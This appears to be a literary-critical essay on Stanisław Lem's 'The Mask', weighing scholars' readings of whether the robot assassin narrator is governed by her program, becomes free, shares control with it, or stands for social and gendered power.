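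Mark Rose also thinks the program wins. In his book "Alien Encounters", he sees the narrator of the first half as a heroic rebel in the manner of Blake and Shelley, for whom people can live authentically only in revolt. Her struggle ends when the human mask comes off, leaving only what Rose sees as a subhuman hunter. In Buck's account, her rebellion helps her enemy, whereas Rose thinks the hunter can no longer rebel. Parker partly agrees with Rose. She compares the hunter to Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator, single-mindedly pushing through every obstacle, but still sees a small possibility of resistance.

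Rose's description of the hunter as a machine without language or consciousness fits the night runs but not the rest of the hunt. It would also remove the best evidence for this reading, because such a machine could not suspect, as the hunter does, that her rebellion was part of the plan and that someone planted her hope.

### A theory that fits whatever she does

Parker suggests that even the iron filings, which should weaken the program, might be another step in it. This is somewhat plausible, since agreeing to the treatment helps her win the monks' trust. But if the program can include an attempt to weaken itself, it is hard to think of anything she could do that would count against the theory. It can explain any obedience as the program working and any rebellion as something the builders foresaw.

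The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about the psychological theories of Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. Either theory could explain both men equally well, which Popper thought was a weakness, although admirers thought it was a strength. The theory that the program controls everything has the same weakness, because it could explain the narrator's behavior whether she killed Arrhodes or rescued him.

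A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a reader begins 60 per cent sure that the program is in control. Imagine 100 possible narrators, 60 of them controlled and 40 free. If half of each group would cut themselves open, then 30 controlled narrators and 20 free ones do so. Among those 50, the controlled ones still make up 60 per cent, so the reader has learned nothing from the scene. The general rule is

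new odds = old odds × P(act if controlled) / P(act if free)

and when the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Buck's account explains the narrator's obedience and her defiance equally well, so neither can support it. A theory that predicted one more strongly than the other could gain or lose support from the story. Suppose that 60 of 100 such narrators are controlled and 40 are free. A critic holds that one in ten of the controlled narrators would cut herself open, against half of the free ones. Then 6 controlled narrators and 20 free ones would do it, and after the mirror scene the reader should be only about 23 per cent sure that the program was in control. If the critic had expected the act mainly from controlled narrators, the same scene would have raised the figure above 60 per cent.

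If the builders could plant her hope of freedom, they could also have planted her suspicion that the hope was false. That suspicion would have been useful to them, because she might stop trying to escape the program if she believed that every attempt was part of it. So a reader who thinks the program produces all her beliefs can't use her belief that it does as evidence.

None of this proves that she is free. A program that accounted for everything would leave the same evidence, and she could detect it no better than the reader can. But the lancet and her doubts on the hunt can't prove that such a program exists. The lock and the needle are better evidence for it, because they show what the builders expected before she had done anything. Buck himself eventually abandons this reading. He regards total programming and complete freedom as opposite extremes, and thinks the program can no longer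 counter the narrator once she has given up even the hope of freedom.

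## The reading in which the machine becomes free

The best evidence that the narrator outgrows her program is a conversation under a larch. In the comic lead-up, she has lost Arrhodes's trail at a fork in the road. One pair of her legs pulls her towards a track white with lime dust, while another scratches at the stones on the way to a small monastery. She hasn't spoken for a long time, and when she practises on a hilltop, her first words are squeaks.

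### The confession

A monk stands at the gate, looking up, perhaps at the dawn. She greets him and asks whether he would help her with a difficult problem. He doesn't move, and she supposes he is paralysed with fear, but he is only thinking it over. He leads her into the garden, sits on the roots of the larch and bends his head towards her without looking at her, as a confessor would.

Before the machine confesses, the monk warns her that he may repeat whatever she says. A priest must never reveal what he hears in confession, but he considers her a being with no will of her own, so he doesn't think the rule covers her.

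She tells him what happened at court, and says that she turned the blade on herself because she saw no other way to save Arrhodes or herself. During the long hunt, rumours about Arrhodes reached her, and she began to think about him again. She came to see that she wanted with all her strength to kill him only because she could no longer love him. She calls this vile, since he owed her nothing and she was taking revenge on him for her own humiliation. Now she wants to keep him from harm, but she doesn't know how to resist the urge that drives her.

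She finds a motive of her own in that urge and condemns the motive, though she could have blamed the urge entirely on the king's builders. She also changes her mind the way people do. She hears things about Arrhodes, thinks them over and decides that he doesn't deserve to die at her hands, without anyone touching her machinery. This is a stronger argument for her freedom than any of her outbursts at court.

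The monk asks whether she knows what she will do if she finds Arrhodes. She knows only what she doesn't want to do, and can't tell what force in her will come out at that moment. He asks whether she wants to be free of her task. She says she wants nothing more, but she would then have no purpose, and the king would have her hunted down. Even a monastery would turn her away, because any competent judge would say that her spirit isn't free. The monk raised the same objection at the start.

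This surprises him. He admits that he knows nothing about mechanisms like her, but he can see and hear her, and she seems to have reason even if she is enslaved. He asks what she feels about the will that drives her. She answers that she may not agree with it, but she is extremely good at tracking, eavesdropping, deceiving and closing in, and she takes satisfaction in being the instrument of a cruel fate. She supposes that her makers wrote the satisfaction into her too. The monk then repeats his first question, and she repeats that she doesn't know. She wishes Arrhodes no harm, but what is written in her may prove stronger than her wish.

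He covers his eyes with his hand and says, "You are my sister." When she asks what he means, he explains that he neither raises himself above her nor lowers himself before her. He says that however much they differ, her ignorance, which she has confessed and he believes, makes them equal before Providence (Polish edition, p. 40).

### What the monk concedes

The monk calls her his sister before anyone has weakened her sting. Hayles's summary gives the impression that the physician treats her first, but the treatment comes later, on page 42 of the Polish edition, and Kandel's translation keeps the same order (pp. 226–229). So the monk can't be rewarding her for giving anything up.

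He has clearly changed his mind about her, though it is less clear what he now thinks. He never says that she has a will after all, and she has just told him that her wish may lose. What he says he believes in is her ignorance. He may be raising her to the level of human beings, whom he takes to be free. Or he may be admitting that he doesn't know what he would do in her place either, and that his own good wishes might fail him. The second meaning fits his words better, since ignorance is the only thing he mentions that they share. It makes her his equal without making either of them free. (Whether ignorance of one's own next act could itself amount to freedom is a separate question.)

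The monk's words do affect her. On her last run she keeps repeating them to herself. She still doesn't understand them, but whenever she dwells on them, something hot spreads through her and changes her (p. 43). The king's builders could hardly have arranged for a monk to call her his sister, so the change at least begins with something they didn't supply. But they also made her able to blush at the ball, and a reader who distrusts that blush may distrust this warmth too.

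### The first Soviet readings

The earliest critics to say that the machine frees herself wrote for the Soviet publications that printed the story. I. V. Petryanov-Sokolov, a chemist who edited *Khimiya i Zhizn*, added an afterword in 1976 called "Three Layers of 'The Mask'". Buck quotes him as seeing a programmed course of thought turn into an unprogrammed one.

"Unprogrammed" can mean two things here. In "God & Golem, Inc." (1964), which Buck cites, Norbert Wiener discusses a draughts program by the engineer Arthur Samuel that learned from its games until it could beat him. Samuel had not written the moves that defeated him, so in one sense its play was unprogrammed. But he had given it the aim of winning. The narrator's conversation with the monk is certainly unprogrammed in the way those moves were. To be free of the king, she would also need an aim that he hadn't given her. Her wish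 to spare Arrhodes is the obvious candidate, since it is the opposite of what the king wants. However, her rebellion would look the same if it had been foreseen.

Buck finds Petryanov-Sokolov's conclusion one-sided. He contrasts it with Lem's remark about the heroine's illusions, which he regards as the opposite extreme, and thinks the two extremes complete each other by the end of the story.

Wróblewski reports that Dariusz Brzostek, in a 2005 essay, attributes the assassin's consciousness to a technical fault and regards her doubts as symptoms of madness. A fault would explain how she comes to have thoughts that nobody planned, but it wouldn't by itself make her free. Brzostek's explanation would support the case for her freedom only if the fault let her act for reasons, as she seems to do when she reconsiders Arrhodes.

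In an essay for the Moscow anthology of 1977, V. Mikhanovsky went further than Petryanov-Sokolov. He wrote that the robot finally defeats its negative program, that good is stronger than evil, and that this is the deep meaning of the story. Buck rejects this and all similar readings because the narrator resolves to make a blade against her fate, whoever it might hurt, and someone who doesn't mind whom she hurts is not fighting for the good.

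That is a fair description of her on page 21, but the confession comes about twenty pages later, and by then she cares a great deal about whom she hurts. Buck's objection therefore refutes the claim that she is good all along, but she could still become good. Mikhanovsky's main difficulty is the word "defeats", because the assassin tells the monk that her wish may not be strong enough, and Arrhodes dies before anyone can find out whether it is.

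### Spirit and sacrifice

Wróblewski gives the fullest argument that she becomes human, and starts it at the mirror, where Mark Rose thought her humanity ended. He relies on the Old Testament scholar Walther Eichrodt, who held that a person is both body and soul at once, rather than something that possesses them. By that standard the court lady is divided, because neither her smile nor her blush belongs to her, and she suspects her own white hands. Once the metal body emerges, her mind and body match, and she leaves behind the false pasts of Tlenix and the others. In Wróblewski's view, this second birth gives her a self that can develop.

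Her love develops along with it. She says that in the gardens she wanted to give Arrhodes her soul and body only as fashion and court manners required (p. 26). Wróblewski compares this with St Paul's description of love in 1 Corinthians and finds it mostly show. On the hunt she comes to care what happens to Arrhodes, and at the monastery she lets the monks blunt her only weapon for his sake. Wróblewski calls this a conscious sacrifice. He concludes that she has a conscience, feels compassion and behaves better than the people around her.

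Friedrich builds on this by comparing the dusting with iron to a baptism, and he stresses that she accepts it voluntarily. He counts three births. The first two, in the king's armoury and at the mirror, produce a machine. The third produces a human personality and takes much longer, ending only beside Arrhodes's body. Friedrich sees the metal form as itself a mask, with a human being underneath. He argues that the lady never quite disappears, since the hunter standing over the dying Arrhodes still thinks in terms of a wedding.

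The sacrifice is the weakest part of Wróblewski's argument. When the monk calls the machine "sister", Wróblewski takes it as approval of what she gives up, but the monk is responding to her ignorance, before anyone has proposed the treatment. If she also wanted the monks' trust, the treatment was not purely for Arrhodes's sake.

Wróblewski also writes that the change the monk's words produced probably "installed itself" in her program for good. If so, she is still following her program, with the monk's addition, and she owes her kindness to him as she owes her cruelty to the king. Someone who thinks she becomes free could reply that people also acquire their consciences from others, usually their parents, and nobody thinks less of a conscience for that.

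Surprisingly, Wróblewski thinks that the machine would have obeyed the king and killed Arrhodes if he had recovered, and that her own words leave no doubt of this. That is too strong, because the words he cites are a question. But the concession shows that he is defending her humanity, not her power to act on it, since someone can have a conscience and still do what it forbids. His English abstract describes a machine that discovers a spirit and sacrifices herself for her lover, and it doesn't mention freedom.

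### The doubt that belongs to her

Buck has a subtler idea of what the narrator gains, which starts from a danger in thinking about oneself. When the narrator examines a feeling, it becomes something separate from her, and she can ask who put it there. In the gardens she does this with her love, decides that it comes from the same source as the "venomous sting", and hates them both (p. 26). If she continues, she will eventually disown everything she can find in herself, leaving only an examining mind with nothing in it that makes it hers.

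He thinks ordinary people avoid this because part of what they use to judge stays hidden from them, however hard they look. To be a person, the narrator would need a hidden part of her own that nobody else had put there.

Buck believes she becomes free on her last run, when she concludes that even her hope of freedom may have been a means of driving her on. Until then she had been sorting her desires into her own and her builders'. Now she can't count any as her own, so she stops sorting. She calls herself "nobly vile and enslaved by freedom" (Polish edition, p. 44). Buck says that at this point she becomes doubt rather than merely having a doubt. She can't disown it as she disowned her love, because she is using it to examine her desires.

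Buck explains the difference with a distinction borrowed from two Soviet psychologists, I. N. Semyonov and S. Yu. Stepanov. Intellectual reflection means checking one's own steps in solving a problem. Personal reflection means making sense of oneself as a whole and reorganising oneself accordingly. In his account, the narrator passes from the first kind to the second. She has begun, if only passively, to define who she is, though she has learned no new fact about her construction.

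He thinks this is also why the program loses control of her. It could turn her warnings to the king's advantage, but she has now lost faith in rebellion as well as obedience, and doubt that complete doesn't lead to any act the program could use.

The argument resembles that of Descartes, who tried to doubt everything and found that he couldn't doubt that he was doubting. Buck can similarly claim that if the narrator doubts, someone exists who doubts, even if the king's men built her. But Descartes's argument only proves that the doubter exists. It doesn't prove that nobody else caused the doubt, or that the doubter can do anything about her situation.

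A more serious problem is that she keeps running after the captors, all the way to the castle, though Buck says her doubt takes away every incentive to act. The king has no reason to care whether his assassin despairs, provided she arrives. The program may have left her doubt unanswered because no answer was needed. Buck also makes her progress look tidier than it is. He presents her plan to defy fate at any price as a deeper stage that follows her disgust at her own love, but his own page references show that the plan comes first.

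Buck is more convincing when he describes how the assassin's questions change. Near the castle she stops looking inside herself for the source of her will and searches for even the faintest sign of whether she will kill (p. 47). Buck finds this very human, since she no longer demands an explanation of herself and would be content with a hint. But he says the truth lies somewhere between total programming and freedom, and that neither the reader nor the characters can find out where.

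### The underground man

Buck sees an early form of the self-examination of Lem's narrator in the revolt of Dostoevsky's underground man, the bitter former official who narrates "Notes from Underground" (1864). He suspects a direct influence, because Lem wrote about Dostoevsky several times. The underground man thinks so much that he can't become anything, whether wicked or honest, a hero or even an insect. Lem's narrator does take the form of an insect, but she also fails to become wicked, honest or a hero.

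The two also share a form of rebellion. The underground man imagines that science will one day produce a table of everything people are going to do. He says a man would then do something stupid or harmful on purpose, to prove that he isn't a piano key for someone else to play. If the table included that as well, the man would deliberately go mad. The narrator's state of mind is very close to this when she wants a blade and doesn't care whom it hits. Both rebellions have the same weakness, since a good enough table would list every act of spite in advance.

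By her last run, the machine has gone further than the underground man, who for all his intelligence never gives up spite as a proof of freedom. She has seen that her builders may have counted on her defiance, and she doesn't respond by looking for a wilder kind. This supports Buck's claim that something in her has changed.

### The narrator as author

Buck's last argument is that the narrator takes over the king's position as author by telling the story. The king was in a sense the author of the plot against Arrhodes, with the narrator as his instrument and Arrhodes as its object. In her own telling, she opens with darkness and cold flames "in the beginning", as if her assembly were the creation of the world. She also reviews the mirror scene like a theatre critic, calling it dramatically pure and true to its style in every detail (p. 29).

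He supports this with an observation by the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin that people in the middle of acting ask why, how and whether they should act, but never who they are. To ask that, they have to look at themselves from outside, as a novelist looks at a character. The narrator does so throughout, treating her earlier self as the heroine of a book. Buck thinks this redirects her rebellion, so that she now resists the idea that anyone else, including the king, should decide what kind of story hers is.

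However, she could narrate events well without having controlled them, just as a prisoner can write an excellent memoir without being free to leave the cell. Buck partly allows for this by saying that, before the confession, her humanity exists only in how she later tells the story. Her literary gifts may not be her own, since the king's builders supplied her language along with the women's histories. When she compares herself and Arrhodes in the gardens to Laura and Filon, the lovers of a sentimental Polish idyll, she may be using material they gave her.

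She calls her account testimony, which people normally give because someone has asked for it. Wróblewski wonders whether she is speaking before Providence, but she never says who is listening. She asks to be spared the part of her testimony about Arrhodes's face at the moment he saw what was inside her, and she leaves it out.

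## The reading in which mind and program share control

Buck leaves the narrator somewhere between total programming and freedom. Hayles tries to describe that middle ground in "(Un)masking the Agent", her book chapter on "The Mask". She starts from the premise that a person must have agency, by which she means the power to make choices, express intentions and carry out actions. She argues that the narrator has some of this power but shares it with her program, and that humans may be in much the same position.

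### A mind that can't see its program

In Hayles's account, the narrator's conscious mind can think anything, but her program determines what she does. Because the mind can't look at the program directly, it has to infer what the program is from what her body does, as an outside observer would. The narrator makes the same point at the ball, when she reflects that nobody can turn an eyeball round to look inside the skull (p. 194).

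The clearest example is the narrator's blush over the fallen fan, a blush she says "did not belong to me" (p. 190). She feels the heat without the emotion that should accompany it, so Hayles concludes that a second agency is at work in the narrator's body, alongside the one that thinks.

The narrator's blush seems foreign to her because no emotion, or anything else in her mind, has set it off. The lack of control alone would not have had that effect, since people can't control their blushes either. Charles Darwin, who gave blushing a chapter in "The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals" (1872), observed that trying to hold back a blush tends to make it worse. He also thought that no physical means could cause one, because something has to affect the mind first.

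Her fear and her love are detached in a similar way. She notices that her reasoning is a little too calm, because the fear that should disturb it remains outside it (p. 199). Her love makes her tremble and quickens her pulse, yet she calls it both very great and very small. When she thinks beyond it, Arrhodes is nothing to her (pp. 208–209). Hayles contrasts this with the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that constant feedback from the body gives the mind much of its content, especially its emotions. The narrator's pulse races, but she has only part of the feeling that should go with it. The wish that comes from her own mind is to be free, and Arrhodes matters to that wish mainly as a possible ally.

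The division is less clear than this suggests, even in the first half of the story. Before Arrhodes arrives in the gardens, the narrator whispers things to herself without knowing whether she will be able to say them to him. Parker thinks that only such attempts to map one's own programming can mark out any area of freedom. But the narrator can't tell where her soul will stumble and calls it her worst enemy, so the obstacle seems to be part of the mind that is looking for it.

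A little later, her tongue goes numb at the mere thought of telling Arrhodes certain things. Whatever locks her speech can apparently respond to her thoughts, or at least to her intention to speak, although she can't inspect it. Hayles discusses only the narrator's ignorance of the program. The program's ability to detect her intentions may be the bigger problem, because it could then block attempts its builders hadn't predicted.

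### Mind and program on the hunt

Hayles thinks the split between mind and program becomes less sharp after the mirror scene, when the narrator begins carrying out the movements written into her metal body. From then on, in Hayles's reading, the two mix uneasily. Her main example is the three-day wait, which the narrator attributes first to the program's cruelty and then to her own pride in hunting. Hayles sees no need to choose between these explanations.

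A small incident at the start of the hunt supports her. The narrator runs out into the dark garden, hears a nightingale singing, and laughs because such a romantic prop is no longer of any use. In the Spanish translation, she can't hold the laugh back. She couldn't control the blush either, but this time she really is amused.

However, her love for Arrhodes ends within moments of the transformation. She remarks that love dies in people too, but over months or years. It looks as if the program has switched off a feeling that was no longer useful. If so, mind and program may work together more smoothly than before, but the program can still change what she feels without her having any say.

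On the night runs, when the narrator no longer knows whether she is tracking anyone, she still calls the urge to keep running her "will" (p. 218). Three pages later she insists that she has a mind and uses it. Hayles reads the runs as evidence of a kind of agency that comes from outside consciousness, and the later claim as evidence that the narrator intends to use the mind her builders gave her for her own purposes rather than theirs.

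These two passages might fit a reading in which mind and program take turns in control better than one in which they blend. A driver on a familiar road can cover ten miles by habit, without remembering any of them, and then think hard about where to park. If the narrator works like this, what she does when she reaches Arrhodes depends largely on whether her mind or her program is in control.

Her motives on the last run are better evidence that mind and program share control (pp. 231–232). She would like to kill Arrhodes of her own accord, because he can't love what she has become. She also thinks he owes her his death, since she is "big with death" and has nobody else to bear it to. Then she imagines killing his captors and saving him, so that his disgust would turn into helpless admiration and she might regain at least herself, if not him.

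Her wish to kill Arrhodes matches the king's aim, but her reason is that of a rejected lover, which the king had no need to supply. If she acted on it, the killing would be partly hers, even though she would be doing what her builders wanted. She still feels this resentment after confessing and condemning it in front of the monk. Her wish to save Arrhodes isn't purely generous either. Hayles's reading accounts for these motives better than either the reading in which the program controls everything or the one in which she becomes free.

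Hayles is less convincing when she looks for the same doubleness in single images. When the narrator bends over the monk's words, she feels as if she had lost a heavy foetus (p. 230). Hayles takes this to mean that the narrator may be shedding the death she carries and giving birth to herself as a free agent, but adds that bending over is also the posture in which the narrator can use her sting. But bending over someone's words is a figure of speech for paying attention, so it isn't evidence of how her sting is positioned.

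### A mask within the mask

Hayles then calls her initial division into question by noting that the narrator's consciousness must come from code, just as her blush does, because the king's craftsmen manufactured her. The woman's body was a mask over the machine, and the thoughtful, human-sounding voice that continues without that body may be a second mask, which leads readers to identify with something much more alien.

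In 2005, Hayles treated whether code could produce consciousness as an open question. She cited Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as confident that it could, and contrasted them with Damasio, who describes feedback between body and brain that relies on chemical messengers computers lack. The narrator has a body that feels heat and follows scents, so Damasio's objection has less force against her than against a desktop computer.

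The word "mask" could mean that the assassin has no mind and describes a struggle that nothing in her experiences. It could also mean that she has a real mind that is aware of only a small part of what goes on in her. The argument from code supports at most the second, weaker claim, because thoughts that depend on a program can still be real, just as human thoughts are real even though they depend on nerve cells.

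A mask also needs someone to look at it. Hayles says the mind is a mask between an alien core and human readers, but only Lem, not the king's builders, had readers in mind. He needed a voice they could follow for fifty pages. Within the story, the builders made the mind to charm Arrhodes and later to outguess him. Yet it also spends months examining itself where he can't hear it, which is odd if it is only a disguise.

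If the narrator's mind is also code, her struggle is between two parts of one program, but there is still a difference between what she can reconsider and what simply happens to her. A knee-jerk reflex and a decision to move house both depend on nerve cells, but only the decision will change in response to a good argument. Similarly, the narrator's view of Arrhodes changes when she hears rumours about him and thinks them over, while thinking does not stop the blush.

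Hayles describes the narrator in the gardens as wanting a will independent of her program, but a being made entirely of code can't have one. The same craftsmen built the part of her that wants to be free and the part that stops her, so we can't treat one side as hers and the other as the king's. If the thinking part is more truly hers, it must be for some reason other than its origin.

### People as programmed beings

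Hayles ends by extending her argument from the narrator to everyone else, and she prepares for this with a discussion of French theory. Drawing on the critic John Johnston, she says that the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan pictured the unconscious as something like a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. In this picture, the unconscious works on language without awareness, and conscious thought grows out of that mechanical process. Freud, by contrast, had imagined an unconscious pull back towards lifeless matter. The ball scene fits Lacan's picture well, because the narrator tries to say something stupid and hears herself being witty.

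The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari took their model from cellular automata. These are rows or grids of finite automata in which each cell's input is the state of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, a single row, the next state of cell number i is

s′ᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

and every cell follows the same rule. On a grid, similar rules can produce a "glider", a small shape that travels across the screen although no cell moves and no rule mentions it. In "A Thousand Plateaus" (1980), Deleuze and Guattari describe the unconscious as a network of this sort, with no centre. They make desire the force that drives it. Hayles takes from them the idea that something can behave as if it had purposes without a conscious mind in charge.

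Hayles borrows from Deleuze and Guattari warily. They write as if any cell could communicate with any other, which makes these automata look much freer than they are. Guattari also moves from the different positions a lock and key can take to the claim that machines have desires, and Hayles finds no reasoning that connects the two. She complains that in the pair's work "much is asserted, almost nothing is demonstrated". Stephen Poole, reviewing her book for the *Guardian*, enjoyed seeing her tell them off for "incurable vagueness".

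Hayles says she wants to show how these theories helped create a climate of opinion in which people think of minds as partly mechanical, not to settle whether the theories are true. That is a reasonable aim, but it means she can't also use the theories as evidence that human agency is partial. But by the end of the chapter she describes our agency, with much less caution, as partial, spread over many processes and mechanical in origin.

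Hayles cites better evidence in a note, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments. In her summary, people began the muscular action of raising an arm before they were aware that they were going to. Libet's 1983 finding was more limited. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about a third of a second before people were aware of wanting to move a hand, but they were still aware of it before the hand moved. He thought this left just enough time for the conscious mind to cancel the act. The note also mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett has criticised the experiments at length. Even on Libet's own account, then, a mind that doesn't start its actions may be able to stop them, and the narrator would only need to stop hers to spare Arrhodes.

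This view of human beings gives the monk's "You are my sister" two possible meanings. The narrator may count as a person, because her uncertainty about whether the program will win implies that she believes she has some free will. Or the monk may count as a programmed being, directed by his biology and culture in ways he can't see. The argument for her personhood is weak, since people can be unsure how a coin will land without thinking that the coin is free. The second meaning is awkward for the monk because he refused to treat her words as a proper confession on the grounds that she had no will of her own, and the same objection would now apply to him.

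Hayles also never says how much agency something needs to count as a person. If any amount is enough, the loop that keeps the narrator running at night might count by itself, but if full control is required, perhaps nobody does.

### One signature or two

If the narrator's mind and program share control, her agency is partial, but that doesn't settle whether she can override her design. If the program can use the sting without her consent, her wish to spare Arrhodes makes no difference, but if it needs her consent, she can save him by refusing.

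Her record at the ball gives some indication of which arrangement is more likely.

| Episode | What the program seems to favour | What she wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fan | A blush | To suppress it | She blushes |
| Conversation with Arrhodes | Wit | To say something stupid | She is witty |
| The parting | No plain warning | To warn him | She can't say it |
| The ready-made pasts | That she adopt one | To adopt none | She adopts none |

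The program prevails in three of the four cases. The exception suggests that some parts of the plan needed her agreement. But the seduction succeeded anyway, so the program may not have exerted much control in that case, and it would surely exert more over the killing.

All four cases also come from the time when, according to Hayles, mind and program were furthest apart. If the two have since mixed, the narrator's reluctance may now help determine what her body does, so those cases are a poorer guide to what she will do. The idea of a mixture does help to explain whose act a killing would be. Hayles is nonetheless definite about the sting, and thinks the program would have killed Arrhodes if he had recovered. If so, the narrator shares control of her motives and perhaps of her pace, but the program can kill without her consent.

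## The reading in which the program stands for social power

Lem never explains how the narrator's program works. Hayles thinks he kept it obscure on purpose, which lets readers interpret it as culture as well as code. Parker had already based a reading on that possibility in "Gendering the Robot" (*Science Fiction Studies*, 1992). In her view, the king's builders do to the narrator what every society does when it teaches its members how a man or a woman behaves. Unlike those members, the narrator receives this teaching all at once and notices it.

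### Gender and language

Parker's first example is the narrator's arrival in the ballroom. A thin string seems to snap inside her, and gender rushes in so violently that she feels dizzy and shuts her eyes. Then she hears words from every side, because language has entered her together with gender (Polish edition, p. 6). A moment earlier, she had seen the people as upright trunks topped with balls, which had wet, shiny buttons that turned towards her. Now she sees them as lords and ladies looking at her, a beautiful woman.

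Parker explains this through Lacan, who held that language exists before children are born and gives them their place in the world. He called the source of this order the symbolic father. Parker sees the king as a literal version of this father, since he gives the narrator both her speech and her sex. She also stresses that the king has made a living thing without a mother, and she regards the snake-headed tools of the assembly line, the needle and the narrator's sting as phallic.

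The narrator does report that gender and language came at the same time, but the symbolic father is Parker's addition, and a reader unfamiliar with Lacan might not see him in the snakes. Hayles points out that the king's promise to his dying mother limits what he can do, so his power isn't purely male either. Friedrich draws a more modest conclusion from the ballroom scene: gender in this story is acquired rather than inborn, and it is hard to tell whether language determines it.

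Parker also applies Lacan to the mirror scene. Lacan thought that infants first see themselves as a single whole when they recognise their reflection, and that this borrowed image becomes a kind of armour they wear for life. Parker compares this with the actual armour the narrator finds, but concedes that the match isn't exact, because the narrator has a sense of being separate from the start and an infant has none before this stage. A more serious difference is that Lacan's infant feels disjointed and sees a whole body in the glass, whereas the narrator sees a perfect body and then watches it come apart.

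### The fan and the farewell

Parker's examples from the courtship need much less theory. At the ball, the narrator slips the loop of her fan off her wrist so that the fan will fall and bring Arrhodes over to her. Lem begins a sentence about Arrhodes's immediate response but breaks it off with an ellipsis. In the next paragraph they are already looking at each other over the mother-of-pearl handle (Polish edition, p. 11). Readers have to fill in that the fan drops, Arrhodes bends down and hands it to her, and she accepts it gracefully. Parker thinks readers can't help filling this in, just as the narrator can't help being stunned by the sight of Arrhodes.

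This is her best example because she can test it on any reader. Hardly any of Lem's readers can have picked up a lady's fan, so they must have learned the routine from novels and films. But the gap only proves that they know what is supposed to happen, and someone who knows that can still leave a fan on the floor.

Arrhodes picks it up, and Parker says that his culture has programmed him to respond to such gestures just as the king's men programmed the narrator to make them. The text supports Parker, because the narrator recites Arrhodes's half of their flirtation as well as her own. She says that perhaps she should ask whether nothing can be done about it, and that he will answer that nothing can, faced with a beauty so perfect that it seems to confirm the hypothesis of the Absolute (p. 13). In the gardens she decides that he would surely be "conventional in his love" and would never accept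 a freedom that included freedom from him (p. 209 in Kandel). Hayles, too, takes this as a hint that he is following a cultural program. So although Arrhodes defied the throne, he courts a woman exactly as the court expects, and the king has no need to program him.

That makes the king's vow look even emptier, because on Parker's reading the king can control a subject who believes he is acting freely. However, custom constrains Arrhodes less than the speech lock constrains the narrator, since he could have walked away from the fan, while she couldn't make her tongue form the words.

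The narrator's farewell shows how convention can defeat her even when nothing blocks her speech. Before the carriage leaves, she tells Arrhodes she wishes that by some miracle he would forget they had met. She sees almost at once that the words are trite, and that nothing she could say would get her out of this "deadly banality" (Polish edition, p. 16). Parker concludes that resistance is useless to someone who doesn't control the language she has to speak. Arrhodes hears the whole sentence and takes it for what ladies say when they are falling in love, whereas if a censor had cut it, he might have wondered what was missing.

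Parker connects this with Mark Rose's idea that "The Mask" is a fable about literature. Rose thinks language and genre bind a writer much as the program binds the narrator, because they come from a culture rather than from the writer. The farewell is a good example, because Lem had chosen to write a Gothic love story and so had to use the same worn phrases that trap his heroine.

The rest of the court looks no freer. The narrator compares the dancers to mechanical mannequins and a servant to a respectful doll, "a living wax corpse" (Polish edition, pp. 14 and 17). Parker lists these comparisons among the ways Lem blurs the line between people and machines. They are stronger evidence because the narrator makes them while she still believes she is a woman, when she has no reason to want others to be machines like her.

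### Power behind a mask

Parker bases her account of the king on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In the first volume of "The History of Sexuality" (1976), Foucault argued that power also produces things, including desires, contrary to the common view that it mostly forbids them. He called sexuality an especially dense transfer point for relations of power. He added that people tolerate power only if a large part of it is masked, so its success depends on how well it hides its workings.

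Much of this fits "The Mask" closely. The king gives Arrhodes someone to want instead of forbidding him anything, and the woman's body literally hides the mechanism built to kill him. Lem can't have got the idea from Foucault's book, though, because his story came out two years earlier.

Foucault's theory fits the story badly in one respect. He wanted people to stop imagining power as something a ruler owns, and he complained that political thinkers had still not cut off the king's head. Lem's story has an actual king, who holds a grudge and employs craftsmen. Parker answers that the king stays in the background and that the narrator expects no release from his death, so the mechanism goes on working without him. But someone did build the mechanism for a purpose, whereas no one decreed that gentlemen should pick up dropped fans. Foucault's idea of power therefore describes what happens to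 Arrhodes better than what happens to the narrator.

Parker also uses Foucault's remark that wherever there is power there is resistance, and that this resistance is never outside power. She applies it to the narrator's suspicion that the builders foresaw her rebellion. Parker suggests that revolt may be one aspect of power, which is why she thinks only a refusal to act could escape the program. This goes further than Foucault, who denied in the same discussion that resistance is bound to lose. A strike depends on the factory it takes place in, but the owners don't usually plan it. Foucault's principle doesn't establish that the narrator's revolt serves the king, so Parker has to rely on what the narrator says about it.

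Parker's argument about Eve has more support in the story. She sees Eve as the first of many beautiful women in literature who bring men death, and she thinks Lem overturns the tradition by showing that a ruler had the narrator made. One of her essay's epigraphs is the passage in "Paradise Lost" where Milton's God says that his creatures can't blame their maker, because they themselves chose to revolt. Lem's king could hardly say that to the narrator, since he had her made to kill. The narrator does feel guilty about avoiding the truth about herself. She calls herself innocent of everything that happened at the ball yet terribly guilty, because she already knew it was all tinsel and was basely grateful for the partitions that kept her from looking further into herself (Polish edition, p. 22). Parker concludes that the narrator sins by avoiding knowledge, unlike Eve, who sinned by seeking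 it.

### "It" and "she"

Parker admires the story but thinks that women are missing from it. The king stands for everyone who holds power and the narrator for everyone programmed to serve it, so Lem ends up writing about oppression in general. Readers never find out whether a woman would experience oppression differently. Parker extends to Lem the critic Alice Jardine's charge that Lacan never got beyond the male subject, and Teresa de Lauretis's objection that Foucault's history of sexuality ignores the differences between men and women.

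She thought that the mirror scene proved her point, because the woman becomes an "it", and what people call neutral usually turns out to be male. Jarzębski's correction that the narrator remains feminine in Polish removes this argument. The feminine noun *maszyna* is weak evidence by itself, since every Polish noun has a gender and the word for a lamp is feminine too. The verbs are stronger evidence, as Kandel showed in a message that Hayles quotes. "I felt" is *czułem* when a man says it and *czułam* when a woman does. For a robot without gender, Lem's pattern gives *czułom*, which Kandel calls an invention that any Polish reader would understand immediately. It adds the ending for "I" to the ordinary neuter form *czuło*, "it felt".

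The narrator uses neuter verbs for herself from the assembly line (*leżałom*) until she takes one more small step in the ballroom (*uczyniłom*), just before the feminine *uczułam*. Months later, when she is a metal insect standing over the dying Arrhodes, she describes her trembling with a feminine verb (*drżałam*).

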